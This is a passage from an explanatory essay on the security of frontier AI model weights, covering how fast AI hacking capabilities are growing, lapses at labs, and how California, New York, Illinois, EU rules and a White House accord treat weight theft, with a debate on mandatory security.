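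Counting repairs is a poor way to measure security. Fixing 18,000 issues is good news, but it also means that Anthropic had at least that many when it was already claiming to stop most attackers. Without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain, nobody can say how much harder theft has become. Amodei wrote that other companies searching with AI were finding problems on a similar scale.

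Attackers have AI tools too. The British government's AI Security Institute tests the hacking ability of frontier models. In 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete alone, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that by spring 2026 the British government put the doubling time for capabilities on test tasks at four months or less. The institute's tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also suggested that models' ability to attack systems on their own was advancing quickly.

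Over the 18 months between Thiergart's estimate and the Financial Times article, the length of task that models can manage would have grown about 5-fold at the slower rate and about 23-fold at the faster rate. The labs' estimated security rose by a fraction of a level in that time.

An invented example shows how much the rate matters. Suppose the hardest single step in breaking into a lab would take a human expert 400 hours, and AI agents can now manage steps that would take the expert 25 hours. The agents' limit must double four times before they can manage the hardest step. The table shows how long this takes if the lab changes nothing, and if it makes the step twice as hard every year.

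| Agents' abilities double every | Lab changes nothing | Lab doubles the difficulty each year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 32 months | 8 years |
| 4 months | 16 months | 2 years |

Steady improvement gives the lab more than five extra years at the slower rate, but only eight extra months at the faster one. A lab can therefore add controls every quarter and still fall behind.

RAND's levels have this problem built in, because each level describes an attacker the lab should stop. If AI lets a criminal group do what only a state could do in 2024, a lab with unchanged controls no longer meets the definition of SL3, even if it has every control on the 2024 list. Hacktron's three researchers and Cathedral's agents are early examples of this, although neither reached any weights.

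The time available to fix flaws is also shrinking. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026, a roughly 700-fold drop. OpenAI took about 14 hours to fix its part of the flaw that Hacktron reported, which is far shorter than the 2022 interval but longer than the 2026 one.

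These figures probably overstate the danger to model weights. Test tasks usually have a known solution and no security team watching, while a real intruder has to stay unnoticed long enough to copy terabytes. Defenders can search their own code for flaws, which attackers mostly cannot see, and labs can use their best models on their own systems months before anyone else has them. Better hacking tools are also little help in bribing an engineer or drilling into a sealed chip. The institute's results matter a great deal for a model that staff use every day over a network, but hardly at all for one kept on drives in a guarded room.

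The labs are better protected than they were in 2024, but it is doubtful whether they are better protected against the people who will be trying to get in. Two avoidable mistakes at Anthropic in March 2026, neither of which required any skill from an attacker, add to that doubt. A misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview before the company meant to announce it, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

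### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the law that most directly addresses held-back models. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

SB 53 doesn't require any particular level of security, so a developer that describes modest security and delivers it has complied. The state can seek up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. That is a small sum compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model. The penalty also gives developers a reason to promise less, since it applies only when they break their own commitments.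 Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "as appropriate" throughout the frameworks, and commitments worded this way are hard to violate.

SB 53 also leaves a gap in the record of thefts. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and nobody was killed or injured as a result, this part of the law would not require the developer to report the theft.

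The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. It requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Under its security chapter, they state which attackers their measures should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and must report a theft of weights to it within days, even if no one was harmed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the part on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act's cybersecurity requirement still applies to it.

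The AI Office can demand documents and impose fines, which makes it the strongest verifier among these bodies. But the Act applies to models that a company puts on the European market, so it is uncertain how far it covers models that a lab keeps solely for its own research, which are the ones whose theft would matter most.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California in requiring large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to keep to what they publish. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Illinois's SB 315 differs by providing for audits. For a held-back model, the value of an audit depends on what the auditor may see. An auditor who reads policies and interviews managers will learn that a lab has a rule about two-person approval, but needs the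 access logs to learn whether colleagues approve requests without looking.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House in September 2026. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, but according to the Associated Press and Forbes, the signatories agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

| Rule | Main duty that bears on weights | Who verifies |
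|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish how unreleased weights are secured, and do it | The developer; the attorney general can sue |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Adequate security; name the attackers it should stop | The EU's AI Office |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator |
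| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo audits | Auditors |
| White House accord | Voluntary internal controls and outside audit | An external auditor, with no legal sanction |

None of these rules tells a lab to reach SL3 or any other level on RAND's scale.

### Whether to make security compulsory

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, wants governments to go further. She told the Financial Times that the labs could, and "should frankly be required to", do a lot more. Aschenbrenner and Brundage argued that labs are deterred from tightening security alone because it would put them at a competitive disadvantage. A rule that applied to every lab would remove that disadvantage.

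Amodei now supports legal requirements too. In 2025, as Arnold recounts, he asked for a federal law that would make labs disclose their safety tests and plans, which he described as codifying what many developers already did. Arnold objected that disclosure cannot stop a foreign intelligence service. In the essay that announced the November delay, Amodei called for much stronger rules. Companies would have to assess security risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, government agencies or licensed firms would test the models, and regulators could block training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Evaluators with the same kind of access as employees would work inside the labs. Such a law would cover held-back models, which most current rules do little to regulate. It would also suit a company that has already paid for better security and wants its competitors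 to do the same.

Opponents of regulation reply that labs already have strong reasons to protect their work, since a theft would give a competitor their most valuable asset. Arnold rejects this view but says it is common among labs, their lobbyists and policymakers who put innovation first. The argument is right about commercial losses but is weaker for a paused model, because the lab expects no revenue from it and its theft might harm strangers far more than the lab.

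The Trump administration has so far sided with the opponents in principle. Its departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said in July 2026 that the president would not create a formal licensing system, and objected to an agency that would require "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out". According to a report by Joe Miller, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #176 Part 2*, the White House was meanwhile using emergency powers to stall the most advanced models. If so, the choice is between written rules and case-by-case decisions by officials, which are too unpredictable for a lab to plan a data centre around.

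A more serious objection is that rules become outdated. Attackers' tools improve every few months, so a law that required RAND's 262 controls in 2026 might force labs to spend money in 2028 on measures that no longer stop anyone. A law could instead name the attacker a lab must stop and leave the means open, as the EU's code partly does. But then somebody has to judge whether the lab succeeds, and RAND's experts disagreed fundamentally about that for the higher security levels. Detailed filings would also give attackers a valuable target, a regulator's archive of every lab's weak points, and each embedded evaluator with an employee's access would add to the insider risk.

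Government help is less controversial than government orders. Rosen said the companies need classified threat assessments and specialised expertise from the state, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack the intelligence governments have. Thiergart suggested tests by the intelligence agencies, and rewards such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for data centres that reach a certain security level.

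Labs' need for money is a weaker reason for public support of their security. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $380 billion a month earlier, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, so both can pay for guards, sealed rooms and more engineers. But they cannot buy secret intelligence or full government vetting of their staff. A government that supplies these could reasonably ask for something in return. The least burdensome request would be prompt, confidential notice of every suspected theft of model weights, including those that have not yet hurt anyone. Labs would remain free to decide how they build things, and at least one outside body would have a better record of suspected thefts than the public has now.
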